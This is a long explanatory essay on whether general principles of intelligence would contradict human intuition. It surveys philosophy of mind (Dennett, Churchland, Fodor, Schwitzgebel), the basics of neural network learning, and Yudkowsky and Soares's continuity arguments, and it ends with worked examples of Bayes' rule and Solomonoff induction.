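# Could the General Principles of Intelligence Be Counterintuitive to Humans?

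## What the question asks

A general principle of intelligence is a statement that explains why many different systems can learn, predict or solve problems, and that is much shorter than a description of any one mind. Physicists have such principles for matter and motion, and some of them conflict sharply with what people expect before they study physics. Nobody has a comparably broad theory of intelligence. Researchers in psychology, philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether there is one to find, and about whether newcomers would find it as odd as modern physics.

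The question is difficult partly because scientists have no agreed definition of intelligence. The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo notes this in *Intelligent Behaviour*, but finds that four features recur in the definitions they offer. Intelligent behaviour is general (it suits many kinds of situation), flexible, directed at goals, and adaptive, meaning that past experience changes it. Coelho Mollo proposes calling a system intelligent if its behaviour shows these features often enough, whatever produces that behaviour. Crows, people and computer programs might all qualify through quite different mechanisms, and Coelho Mollo warns against assuming at the outset that they share one.

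In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine containing only a gigantic table that lists a sensible response to every possible input. Its outward behaviour would match a person's. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, which seems right, but the example still shows that intelligent behaviour does not by definition require a principle behind it.

### Three questions that run together

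People who doubt that anyone will ever understand intelligence often have several doubts at once. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a sense that there may be no general principles, or that they may be "too weird or too complicated" for humans to comprehend. These are three separate doubts, and answering one leaves the other two open: there may be no compact principles to find, there may be compact principles that conflict with human intuition, or there may be principles that humans cannot understand, whether or not they would seem strange.

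Special relativity is compact, counterintuitive and learnable. Its two postulates are that the laws of physics are the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity and that light in a vacuum has the same speed for all of them. Together they imply that two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether two distant events happened at the same time, and both be right. Almost nobody expects this, but undergraduates learn it in a few weeks.

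A telephone directory is the opposite on the first two counts. Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010), in *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, point out that no simple edit to the first half of the Manhattan phone book will produce the numbers in the second half. A full description of the directory can't be much shorter than the directory itself. Yet no entry conflicts with common sense, and anyone who can read can follow every line.

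Something can be compact and still be impossible for some minds to learn. The rules of chess fit on a page, but no dog will ever learn them. It would be odd to call chess counterintuitive to dogs, though, because they have no expectations about chess for the rules to contradict.

"Compact" also needs care, because what sounds simple depends on the listener. The *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* page contrasts Maxwell's equations, which govern electricity and magnetism, with the explanation "My neighbor is a witch; she did it!" The witch sounds simpler to many people, but they are supplying most of the content from what they already believe about witches, minds and malice. Computer scientists avoid this problem by measuring an object's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A computer has no beliefs about witches, so the witch explanation would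 need a very long program, while Maxwell's equations would need a short one.

### Counterintuitive to whom, and when

An intuition is a judgement that comes readily, without explicit reasoning. Experts and laypeople can have completely different intuitions, so calling a principle counterintuitive is incomplete without saying to whom. It means that the principle conflicts with what a particular group expects before learning the theory. For example, a statistician who has spent twenty years on small data sets has firm expectations about how many adjustable numbers a model should have, while most other people have none. A discovery on that subject could shock the statistician without surprising most other people.

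Whether an idea is counterintuitive also depends on when people judge it. Educated writers once thought it absurd that people might live on the far side of a round Earth without falling off, but schoolchildren now take it for granted. Relativity often comes to feel natural to physicists who work with it for years. Hardly any successful theory would count as counterintuitive if the test were how it feels to people who have mastered it.

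In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list seven qualities they want in a theory of how neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, learn from data. One is that it be "intuitive", which they explain as simple, illuminating and satisfying. They mean that the theory should make sense once someone has learned it. Such a theory could still contradict what nearly everybody, including its discoverers, believed beforehand.

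### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Fitting a curve to points on a graph is the same activity in miniature, and *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, has a good small case. Take 18 evenly spaced points on a smooth curve with a single hump, and pretend not to know the curve. Take also a stock of ready-made wavy functions, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and build a candidate curve by adding them together in adjustable amounts:

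f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₙφₙ(x)

The weights w are the parameters. Fitting means choosing them so that the curve passes as close as possible to the points.

With 15 functions the curve cannot pass through all 18 points, but with 18 functions exactly one choice of weights makes it do so. The error at those points drops to zero, but the curve now swings wildly between them and matches the original hump less closely than the 15-function version. This is called overfitting, which means matching the data used for fitting closely but performing poorly everywhere else. Good performance on cases the learner has not seen is called generalization, and it is the goal of training a network.

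With 40 functions, the data no longer determine the weights, because infinitely many choices fit all 18 points exactly. Some of these fits are well behaved and others are terrible, and the fitting method determines which one the learner finds. A learner's preference for some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called its inductive bias.

A neural network replaces the stock of wavy functions with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by weights, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed nonlinear function; its output then feeds the next layer. The numbers going in might be the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and the number coming out a score for "cat". Before training, the parameters are random and the scores are worthless. Training consists of showing the network examples, measuring how wrong its outputs are (a single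 number, the loss), and adjusting every parameter slightly so as to reduce it. In symbols, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

where θ stands for all the parameters together and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters the other way, and η sets the size of the step. The procedure, gradient descent, resembles walking downhill in fog by feeling the slope underfoot, except that this hillside has as many dimensions as the network has parameters. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions.

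After training, researchers run the network on a test set, which *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) defines as a set of data points left out of the training data. A network that had only memorized its training examples would do badly on this test. Memorization is possible because a modern network's parameters may outnumber its data points by several orders of magnitude, as *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation* (2026) notes. The curve with 40 functions is in the same position, but to a much smaller degree.

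Generalization also connects the technical subject to the philosophical one. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), an explanation of a network needs to show how it applies regularities in its training data to new data. Those regularities come from the world, which is compressible because it has natural laws, meaning that a short statement can describe many observations. Telephone directories contain few such regularities, so a network trained on them would have little to generalize from.

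### Three levels at which a principle might hold

A principle of intelligence could be a claim about how an ideal reasoner would think, how systems become intelligent, or what happens inside intelligent systems.

The distinction adapts a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. As Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Marr separated three levels: the abstract problem a system solves and its ideal solution, the algorithm that approximates that solution, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In their example of bird flight, the same aerodynamics apply to every bird, but species differ in how they flap and soar. The physical parts matter least for general principles, since a law that held only for neurons or only for silicon would not be general. Learning needs its own category, because no programmer writes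 the algorithm that a trained network runs. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) accordingly separates the study of learning from the study of the representations and algorithms in the finished model.

Probability theory is the standard example of a principle for the ideal reasoner. The probabilities that any forecaster gives to rain and to no rain tomorrow should add up to 1. Actual reasoners break such rules. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which the probability judgements of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, were systematically incoherent in ways that resembled human incoherence. These errors don't count against the rules, which concern how one ought to reason.

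If we know what problem a system has to solve, we can sometimes even predict its mistakes. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text, so we would expect it to do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where that shouldn't matter. This happened when GPT-4 was asked to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30, which presumably appears more often in writing, but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29.

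There is a clear case that the learning process can be described compactly. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) remark in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. Simon and colleagues list four ingredients of the process: the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the task and the learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four. It is less clear whether they amount to a theory, since a short description of how to train a network does not explain why the training works well.

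The algorithm that a trained network ends up running is harder to describe. Anyone with access to the network can read every parameter and intermediate result, which in one sense is a complete description, but an enormously long one. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that nobody could offer a compact one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to produce one by reverse-engineering the algorithms inside trained networks. By contrast, the programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, wrote its code by hand, so they can say what each piece is for.

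Disputes about intelligence can go wrong when the two sides are talking about different levels. For example, both sides may be partly right in the old argument over whether human thought follows rules like those of logic or grammar. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) defends the possibility that a system of rules correctly describes the problem people are solving, while the mechanism that approximates the solution is closer to a neural network and contains no such rules.

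### Four views

The hope for a physics-like theory is about as old as the field. In 1955 John McCarthy, the mathematician who gave artificial intelligence its name, drafted a proposal with three colleagues for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Its working conjecture was that learning and every other feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it (reproduced in Nilsson's 2012 memoir, *John McCarthy*). This doesn't require the description to be short, since a long list such as a telephone directory can also be precise.

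McCarthy later suggested that human-level AI might require "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and ...", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming before the engineering project. Salamon and colleagues read this as a bet that the essentials would fit into a compact theory like special relativity. BBVA OpenMind's *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, which dates the remark to 1978, reads it as resignation. An interview with McCarthy in Johnson (1984), *The State of the Art*, favours the hopeful reading, but with a large qualification. He said that AI might "fall to brilliance so that all we lack is one Einstein", but thought it more likely to be a slow science like genetics, in which about a century passed between Mendel's peas and the double helix.

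People who hope to find general principles of intelligence can still disagree about whether those principles will be intuitive. On the *revision view*, the principles will overturn common sense about minds, much as relativity overturned common sense about time. On the *continuity view*, people can reach them by extending ideas they already understand. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* leans toward the continuity view and calls its own position "rather more boring" than the alternatives.

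On the *patchwork view*, there is nothing compact to discover, because intelligence is a collection of special solutions to particular problems. It is often compared to a Swiss army knife. On the *limits view*, the principles, or the workings of capable minds, may be beyond human understanding, however long people study them.

Someone can hold one of these views about learning and another about what learning produces. *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, praises search and learning as general methods that keep improving as computers get faster. It also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. McCarthy (2004), who preferred to build machines on logic, wrote in a set of slides that if logic led to human-level AI, people would by then understand how to represent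 the information needed to achieve goals. He added that a learning or evolutionary system might get there "without the understanding".

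## The case that the principles will contradict common sense

People think about minds all day, mostly for practical reasons. Someone who wonders whether a colleague will come to lunch considers what the colleague wants and believes, and gives no thought to neurons. The revision view starts from this ordinary fact:

1. People use everyday ideas about minds to predict, explain and deal with one another.
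2. Ideas can serve that purpose without describing the mechanism that produces the behaviour.
3. In subjects where intuitions developed for practical use and not for describing mechanisms, scientists have often replaced them.
4. So a correct theory of the mechanisms behind intelligence will probably conflict with everyday ideas about minds.

The first step is hard to deny. *The Singleton Fallacy*, a paper about criticisms of language models, illustrates the second with a person who struggles with a chainsaw and complains that it doesn't want to start. People say this without having any theory that chainsaws have desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this habit the intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because that makes its behaviour easier to predict. The third step relies on precedents from other sciences, of which physics is the best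 known.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not yet follow. A tool for predicting people might contain no claims about mechanism, in which case no theory of the mechanism could contradict it. Passengers can use a railway timetable without any beliefs about engines, and nothing they later learn about engines will contradict it. A defender of the revision view therefore has to find something that common sense gets wrong about how minds work, not just something it leaves out. Dennett, Paul Churchland and Eric Schwitzgebel have each proposed a candidate.

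### Competence without comprehension

In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett challenges the common-sense belief that skill comes from understanding. In 1868, R. B. MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that according to the theory of evolution, for anyone making a perfect machine "it is not requisite to know how to make it", and called this a "strange inversion of reasoning". Dennett agrees with that description but doesn't share MacKenzie's outrage. Natural selection keeps the variants that work, and over enough generations this produces eyes and wings, although nothing in the process understands optics or flight.

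Dennett finds the same inversion in Alan Turing's work on computation. Before Turing, computers were people, many of whom had degrees in mathematics. In 1936 Turing showed that a machine could do their work by following rules that refer only to the symbol in front of it and its own current state. For example, a machine can add one to a binary number with two rules, starting at the right-hand digit. If the digit is 1, the machine changes it to 0 and moves one place left. If it is 0 or blank, the machine changes it to 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it produces 1100 (twelve). The rules give the right answer for every binary number, though neither refers to quantity or addition.

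Animals provide more examples. A cuckoo chick pushes its host's eggs out of the nest and so gets all the food, but it has no idea why this helps. A caddis fly larva builds a food sieve whose design resembles that of a lobster trap. Trap-makers have thought of most of the reasons for the trap's design, but nobody had thought of the reasons for the sieve's design until biologists worked them out.

In a 2012 essay in *The Atlantic*, which the blog post *competence without comprehension* (2012) quotes, Dennett blames education for making it hard to believe that competence can arise without comprehension. We expect children to become competent by coming to understand, and for human beings this is almost always the right approach. Dennett suspects that this habit is one of the main sources of scepticism about both evolution and artificial intelligence. If he is right, this closely fits the first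 three steps of the argument, because a rule that works well for raising children is wrong as a general account of how skill can arise.

The case is a good one, but it combines two claims, and the first has stronger evidence. The first is that competence doesn't require comprehension, as any pocket calculator shows. The second is that comprehension itself is built out of parts that comprehend nothing. Dennett calls people who resist Turing's inversion "mind creationists" and gives the philosopher John Searle as a leading example. This is unfair to Searle, because he accepts that competence can exist without comprehension. In his most famous thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese answers by following a rulebook. Searle denies only that adding more of this competence would ever amount to comprehension.

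Dennett answers that denial with an example from biology. Our cells contain trillions of protein machines that haul, cut and proofread. None of them is alive, yet together they make a living thing. He sees no reason why comprehension can't likewise be made from parts that don't comprehend. He also has doubts about his own slogan, because the more competent a system becomes, the less persuasive it is to insist that it comprehends nothing. On this account, comprehension comes in degrees, and the common-sense view that a creature has either a full mind or none is mistaken.

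Dennett's inversion shows that at least one true and very general statement about intelligence struck intelligent people as absurd. But it mostly identifies what a capable system can do without, and doesn't explain why a few mindless processes produce competence when most produce nothing. It also applies to Ned Block's imaginary table of responses, which would be competent without comprehending anything. And people who grew up with calculators don't find it strange that a machine can add without knowing what numbers are, though many still resist the same idea about conversation.

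### Folk psychology as a theory

The philosopher Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, aimed at something much larger: the whole everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires, hopes and fears. He called it folk psychology and argued that it is a theory in the same sense as a theory in physics. Compare two laws, the first from mechanics and the second adapted from Churchland's list:

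If x has mass m and a net force f acts on x, then x accelerates at f/m.

If x hopes that p, and x discovers that p, then x is pleased that p.

The gaps in the first law take numbers, while p in the second stands for a proposition, such as "it will be sunny tomorrow". This is why philosophers call beliefs and hopes propositional attitudes. The law that folk psychology relies on most has the same form: if someone wants p, believes that doing q would bring about p, and is able to do q, they will do q unless another desire stops them.

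If this is a theory, it could be false. People feel certain that they have beliefs because they seem to notice them by looking inward, but Churchland compares this to the certainty of ancient stargazers, who could see the heavens turning every night. Introspection is not exempt from doubt, and psychologists have tested its reliability by experiment.

He then makes three criticisms of folk psychology. The first is that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, the creative imagination, the retrieval of memories, differences in intelligence between people, or how anyone catches a fly ball on the run. The second is that it has stagnated. We explain one another's behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did, and we now apply folk psychology only to humans and the higher animals, though people once used it to explain the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury. The third is that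 it is isolated from the sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into one account of what a human being is, and beliefs and desires have no obvious place in it.

The gap in the four-step argument also weakens most of the first charge. If folk psychology has nothing to offer on sleep, then no theory of sleep can contradict it. But folk psychology does have a view of how learning works, which is that we acquire and store beliefs. Churchland observes that infants have to learn how to form and handle beliefs in the first place, and that animals learn a great deal without language. An account that presupposes beliefs can't explain how a creature comes to have them. The common-sense view of learning may well be wrong, then, unless thought has a language-like form from birth, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed in 1975.

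Churchland also imagined a possible replacement for folk psychology. Brain states might be solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions, with laws governing how they move and change. A spoken sentence would be a one-dimensional projection of such a shape. It would carry real information about the state that produced it but leave most of that state out. Churchland offered this as speculation, to challenge the idea that thinking must resemble talking. He concluded only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

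One popular objection is that eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts it must believe it. Churchland answers with a seventeenth-century parallel in which someone denies that living things contain a vital spirit. A critic replies that a speaker without vital spirit would be dead, and that the dead make no assertions. The reply fails because the critic assumes the theory in dispute, as does anyone who says that eliminativism refutes itself.

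A better objection is that folk psychology was never a theory. Van der Burg and Eardley (2000), in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?*, accept that Churchland's argument is valid but reject its premise that folk psychology is a theory. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, likewise denies that our everyday understanding of people is a rough scientific theory about inner states that cause behaviour. If they are right, neuroscientists could discover almost anything about the brain without contradicting our talk of beliefs.

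### Fodor's reply

Fodor, the most prominent defender of folk psychology, agreed with Churchland that it makes claims about inner causes. He thought the claims were largely true, because folk psychology predicts behaviour extremely well. For example, two strangers agree by telephone to meet under a station clock at noon next Thursday, and both arrive within minutes of each other. Each predicted the other's behaviour without knowing anything about the other's brain, and no neuroscientist could have made the prediction from brain scans. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), reviewed at length in *Staving Off Catastrophe* (Jones, Mulaire and Stich, 1991), Fodor wrote that the collapse of folk psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

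Churchland had conceded the success in advance, and even called it remarkable, but he argued that practical success may owe little to the theory that accompanies it. Alchemists believed that spirits such as mercury and sulphur gave metals their properties, yet what control they had over their materials came mainly from craft knowledge that masters passed on to apprentices. This argument works less well for the appointment example, where the prediction seems to follow directly from the rule about beliefs and desires.

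Fodor's second defence relied on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a cognitive system, whatever the system is made of. He was an early proponent of this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)*. If beliefs are roles, then discoveries about neurons can't displace them, any more than discoveries about silicon could show that there are no computer programs. Churchland replied by inventing a functionalist alchemist, who concedes that there are no spirits but insists that "being ensouled by mercury" is also defined by its role, as whatever state makes a substance shine, melt when heated and combine with others in the same state. By this reasoning, alchemy is basically correct and no discovery in chemistry could refute it.

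The joke shows that abstractness alone can't save a theory, but not that folk psychology resembles alchemy. Chemists gave up alchemy once they had a rival theory that did the alchemists' job far better, and nobody has a rival to folk psychology that better predicts whether people will keep appointments. Fodor's reply is therefore good evidence that "belief" and "desire" refer to something real in people, but much weaker evidence about how that something works or how anyone acquires it, which a theory of intelligence would have to explain.

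Fodor's defense of common sense also required revising it somewhat. He set three conditions for vindicating common sense: a respectable science must recognize states that can be true or false (or, for desires, satisfied or not), that cause things, and that mostly obey the everyday generalizations. A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam poses a problem. Imagine a distant planet, Twin Earth, with an atom-for-atom duplicate of everyone on Earth, but where the liquid in the rivers is a different compound that looks like water. When you and your duplicate each think "water is wet", common sense counts the two beliefs as different because they are about different liquids. Fodor held that a science of the mind should count them as the same, since the two brains are identical and would have the same effects in the same surroundings.

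Fodor accepted that psychologists must sort mental states differently from the way common sense does. Jones and colleagues suspected that states sorted in the new way would fail two of Fodor's own three conditions. They added that if defending explanation by beliefs and desires took this much revision, perhaps that kind of explanation really was in trouble.

Common sense could be wrong in some parts and right in others. Eliminativists have usually rejected only parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* cites the eighteenth-century philosophers Holbach, who denied free will, and Hume, who arguably denied that there is a lasting self. Someone could likewise keep using the concept of belief to predict what colleagues will do, but reject the idea that learning consists of storing beliefs.

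### Schwitzgebel's argument from inconsistency

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Weirdness of the World*, argues that common sense about the mind is inconsistent. If he is right, whatever theory turns out to be true must clash with common sense. He calls a position bizarre if most people without special training confidently believe it is false, even if they have never put that belief into words. Relativity is bizarre in this sense, so a bizarre position can be correct.

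His argument begins with the historical claim that every philosopher who has worked out a detailed account of how minds fit into the world has ended up saying something bizarre. Descartes held that cats and dogs feel nothing. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century defender of common sense, held that material objects have no causal power and can't even keep their shape unless immaterial beings intervene.

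Schwitzgebel considers three explanations. He prefers the explanation that common sense contradicts itself on these matters, so no consistent theory can respect all of it. A second explanation is that sensible theories exist but are too dull to attract anyone. He replies that they should still attract at least a few people. A third is that the subject is hard and nobody has found the sensible theory yet, but philosophers have tried for centuries without getting any closer, and the most thorough of them tend to have the strangest systems.

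Definitions of pain show how general principles can contradict common sense. If pain is a particular state of a human-like brain, then an octopus probably feels no pain, and an intelligent alien with a different anatomy couldn't feel any, even if it screamed. If pain is instead whatever state is caused by injury and leads to flinching and avoidance, then a vast contraption of beer cans and wire could be in pain if it were arranged in the right way. It would also be impossible to feel pain with unusual causes and effects, such as pain that comes on after light exercise and makes a person snap their fingers.

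The philosopher David Lewis proposed a compromise in which a state counts as pain if it normally plays the role of pain in the creature's population. On one reading of "normally", a tyrant could cure his agony by killing most of the people whose brains work like his. Most of us want to reject all these results, but a detailed theory of pain apparently has to accept at least one.

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind*, argues that if the common-sense beliefs can't all be true together, any consistent theory that takes a position on each of them must deny at least one. This extends the claim from the theories philosophers have produced so far to every possible theory, which he calls universal bizarreness.

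Its companion, universal dubiety, is the claim that none of the main options deserves much more than 50% confidence. The options are that everything is material, that souls exist alongside matter, that only minds exist, or some compromise or rejection of all three. Schwitzgebel gives three reasons. First, experts disagree, and anyone who had to defend a favourite theory for six hours against the world's best philosophers would probably struggle. Second, no instrument detects consciousness, so there is no experiment to settle the matter. Third, physicists don't yet understand the universe well enough to say what kinds of thing it contains.

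The weakest step in the argument is the choice among explanations. Centuries of failure are suggestive, but people also failed to fly for centuries before they succeeded. Schwitzgebel limits his claim to questions that have always attracted absurd answers, which makes it more plausible but less surprising. His definition is also broad. Few people had an opinion about whether beer cans could feel pain before a philosopher asked them, and a reaction to a story about beer cans may not deserve as much weight as the belief that dogs feel pain. Still, the pain example is hard to dismiss, and Schwitzgebel needs only one set of firm beliefs that can't all be true.

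### From consciousness to intelligence

Schwitzgebel's argument is about consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as feeling pain or seeing red. Extending it to intelligence would require showing that most people hold confident beliefs about how intelligence works, that those beliefs can't all be true, and that a complete theory must take a position on each of them.

The first two conditions are not out of reach. Consider three statements:

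- Anything that reliably solves hard problems understands them.
- A machine that blindly follows rules understands nothing.
- A machine that blindly follows rules can reliably solve hard problems.

Many people would accept each of these claims on its own, but at least one must be false. Dennett's inversion is unsettling because of the same conflict.

The transfer fails at the third condition. A researcher could explain why a trained network recognizes cats in photographs it has never seen, and predict how often it will be wrong, without taking a view on whether the network understands cats. Calling such a theory incomplete because it doesn't explain understanding amounts to asking for a theory of understanding, or perhaps of consciousness. A general principle of intelligence could be true and useful without providing one. A theory of pain can't set pain aside in this way, because pain is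 what it has to explain.

Universal dubiety transfers even less well to intelligence. No instrument measures consciousness, but anyone can count a network's errors on a test set. If two theories of learning predict different error rates, an afternoon's work may be enough to find evidence against one of them.

Schwitzgebel also makes a more modest argument that does carry over. Evolution and social life shaped our opinions about minds, and neither rewarded accuracy about cases far outside daily experience. Common sense has already proved a poor guide to physics, evolutionary biology, medicine and probability theory. Probability theory matters most here because it is one of the best existing candidates for a principle of ideal reasoning. This is the four-step argument again, and it gives reason to expect that the principles will contradict common sense but doesn't guarantee it.

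Contradictions with common sense are also more likely in some parts of the subject than in others. Common sense is made for predicting what other people will do, and a theory that contradicted its successes there would probably be wrong. The way billions of parameters change during training is as remote from daily life as anything in physics, but few people other than specialists have expectations about it that a theory could violate.

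## The case that the principles extend ideas we already have

A theory can overturn some of our beliefs and still be built from familiar parts. Biochemists explain living things with the same chemistry that explains rust and vinegar, and people who hold the continuity view expect a similar kind of explanation for intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares defend a version of this view in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they give four reasons to think intelligence is intelligible.

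### Yudkowsky and Soares's four reasons

One reason is that people who declared something beyond explanation have a poor record. The vitalists believed that chemistry and physics could never account for life. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were coming back to a belief in something beyond ordinary forces, and that this "unknown thing is a vital principle". A shorter companion page, *Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, imagines someone at the time asking how our tiny minds could ever comprehend the force that animates flesh, when there was much to understand about life that nobody had yet worked out.

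The failure of vitalism fits the continuity view especially well, because biologists needed more chemistry to explain life, not a new kind of force. But the record of solved mysteries is less impressive than it looks, because an unsolved mystery never counts against optimists, since someone may still solve it. Mathematicians have also proved that some things are impossible, including one that matters later in this section.

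The second reason is that repetition suggests regularity. Thousands of years ago nobody knew what fire was, but anyone could see that it burned in much the same way in many places. This suggested that there was something to understand about fire, unlike last week's winning lottery numbers. Human intelligence shows a similar repetition across different tasks. Bees build hives and can't build dams, but more or less the same genes that let people chip handaxes also let them invent agriculture and nuclear reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if people had needed to grow a special brain area to build reactors, neuroscientists could reasonably suspect that there were no deep principles to find.

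This is good evidence against the most extreme patchwork view, on which every task needs its own solution. Evolution can't have selected people for their ability to design reactors, so brains must contain something that works far beyond the tasks that shaped them. But that could be a large collection of general-purpose tricks with no compact principle behind it. Repetition also doesn't make an explanation intuitive. In a fire, atoms rearrange into more tightly bound combinations and release the difference in energy as heat, an explanation that would have startled a Greek philosopher who thought fire was an element.

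Yudkowsky and Soares also point to a gap between two things people already know. Neuroscientists can describe single neurons, and anyone can explain that Bob went shopping alone because he was angry with Alice, but hardly anything connects the two. Like Fodor, they observe that ordinary people predict behaviour better than models of the brain do, so there must be structure in a person that is knowable without simulating neurons. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, as if their brains were repeating a stable calculation. This shows that there is more to learn about particular people, but a full account of one patient's joke might be long and might apply to nobody else.

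Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason is that researchers have already made progress. They consider the questions of what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, what it means for evidence to fit a hypothesis, and how much simplicity a better fit is worth to be solved, and name the Solomonoff prior and the likelihood ratio among the answers. This reason bears most directly on the continuity view because it offers principles to inspect. It doesn't commit them to thinking that every mind is simple, and they doubt that a system like ChatGPT has a complete short description, since the machinery behind one behaviour might occur in a thousand places inside it.

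### Whether intuition can be retrained

Even if the principles seem strange at first, they may not stay strange. In *Think Like Reality*, Yudkowsky (2007) argues that strangeness is a fact about the observer. The universe followed quantum physics for billions of years before there was life on Earth, so it makes little sense to call quantum physics weird. People find it weird because evolution equipped them to chase solid objects such as tigers. An intuition is in effect a model of which events are likely, and someone who is repeatedly surprised by the facts needs a better model. Yudkowsky adds that nobody can force this change, and that pretending a theory feels natural only hides one's confusion.

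He explains where intuitions come from in much the same way as the account behind the revision view. He accepts that quantum physics conflicts with untrained intuition, and denies only that the conflict has to last.

Readers who commented on the essay differed on whether relativity still felt strange. Hal Finney wrote that it no longer seemed odd after he had known about it for so many years. Another reader accepted relativity but still wondered which "now" was the real one. Stuart Armstrong thought that finding physics strange could help, because someone used to strange laws can cheerfully accept the next one, while someone who has retrained their intuitions has to start again.

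Yudkowsky replied in the comments that when a theory seems bizarre, either the theory is wrong or the intuition needs reshaping. He regretted using quantum physics as his example, since physicists still argue about what it means. He also warned that people should be very sure what reality is before they conform their intuitions to it. This seriously limits how far we can retrain our intuitions about intelligence, because there is no agreed theory of it yet.

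### From Bayes' rule to Solomonoff induction

The best-developed candidate for a theory of ideal learning starts from Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to change their confidence in a hypothesis when evidence comes in. For two competing hypotheses, A and B, it is

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the lights go out when someone turns on the kettle and the heater together. An overloaded circuit makes this very likely, say 90%. A malicious witch could have done it, but she could just as easily have soured the milk or caused a hundred other misfortunes, so the witch hypothesis gives this outcome a probability of only about 1%. The likelihood ratio is 90. Someone who first thought the witch ten times as likely as the circuit should now favour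 the circuit by 9 to 1, and by 810 to 1 if the same thing happens again. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that witchcraft is a bad explanation partly because it can explain so much, and Bayes' rule makes that remark precise.

Bayes' rule doesn't specify what odds to start with. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to set them. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that his method combines two old maxims. Epicurus taught that we should keep every theory consistent with the observations. William of Ockham advised keeping only the simplest, a rule now known as Occam's razor. Solomonoff's method, called Solomonoff induction, keeps every consistent theory but gives the simpler ones more weight.

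The method treats observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and hypotheses as computer programs that print such strings. A program fits the data if its output begins with the string observed so far. A program p that is |p| bits long gets a weight of 2^−|p|, which is the chance of producing it by flipping a fair coin once for each bit. The probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that fit it:

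P(x) = sum of 2^−|p| over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next symbol will be a is then P(xa) ÷ P(x), where xa is the string x followed by a.

Suppose the string so far is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 20 bits long and prints 01 five times, then 1 forever. (Real programs would be longer, but the arithmetic works the same way.) Their weights are 2^−10 and 2^−20, so the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer one. The shorter program predicts a 0 next and the longer one predicts a 1, so the probability of a 0 is 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If a 1 appears, the shorter program no longer fits, and the longer one gets all the weight. The full method does this with infinitely many programs.

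### What the theory guarantees, and why no computer can run it

The main guarantee has a surprisingly short proof, which Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, sets out. Imagine a pool of predictors, each with a weight w, and a mixture that adds up their weighted predictions. Because each predictor is one of the terms in the sum, the probability that the mixture gives to any string is at least w times the probability that the predictor gives to it. Now score each forecaster by its log loss, which is large when it gave a low probability to what actually happened. Taking logarithms gives

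loss of the mixture − loss of the predictor ≤ log₂(1/w)

For a predictor with a weight of 2^−10, the right-hand side is 10 bits. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most 10 bits, even over a billion symbols.

When a program generates the sequence without any randomness, the number of wrong guesses is also limited. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this limit as about 1.4 times the length of the program in bits. A learner would make at most about 14 mistakes in total on the 10-bit pattern and about 28 on the 20-bit pattern. When the sequence is partly random, like the tosses of a bent coin, the predictions converge on the true probabilities if some program could compute them.

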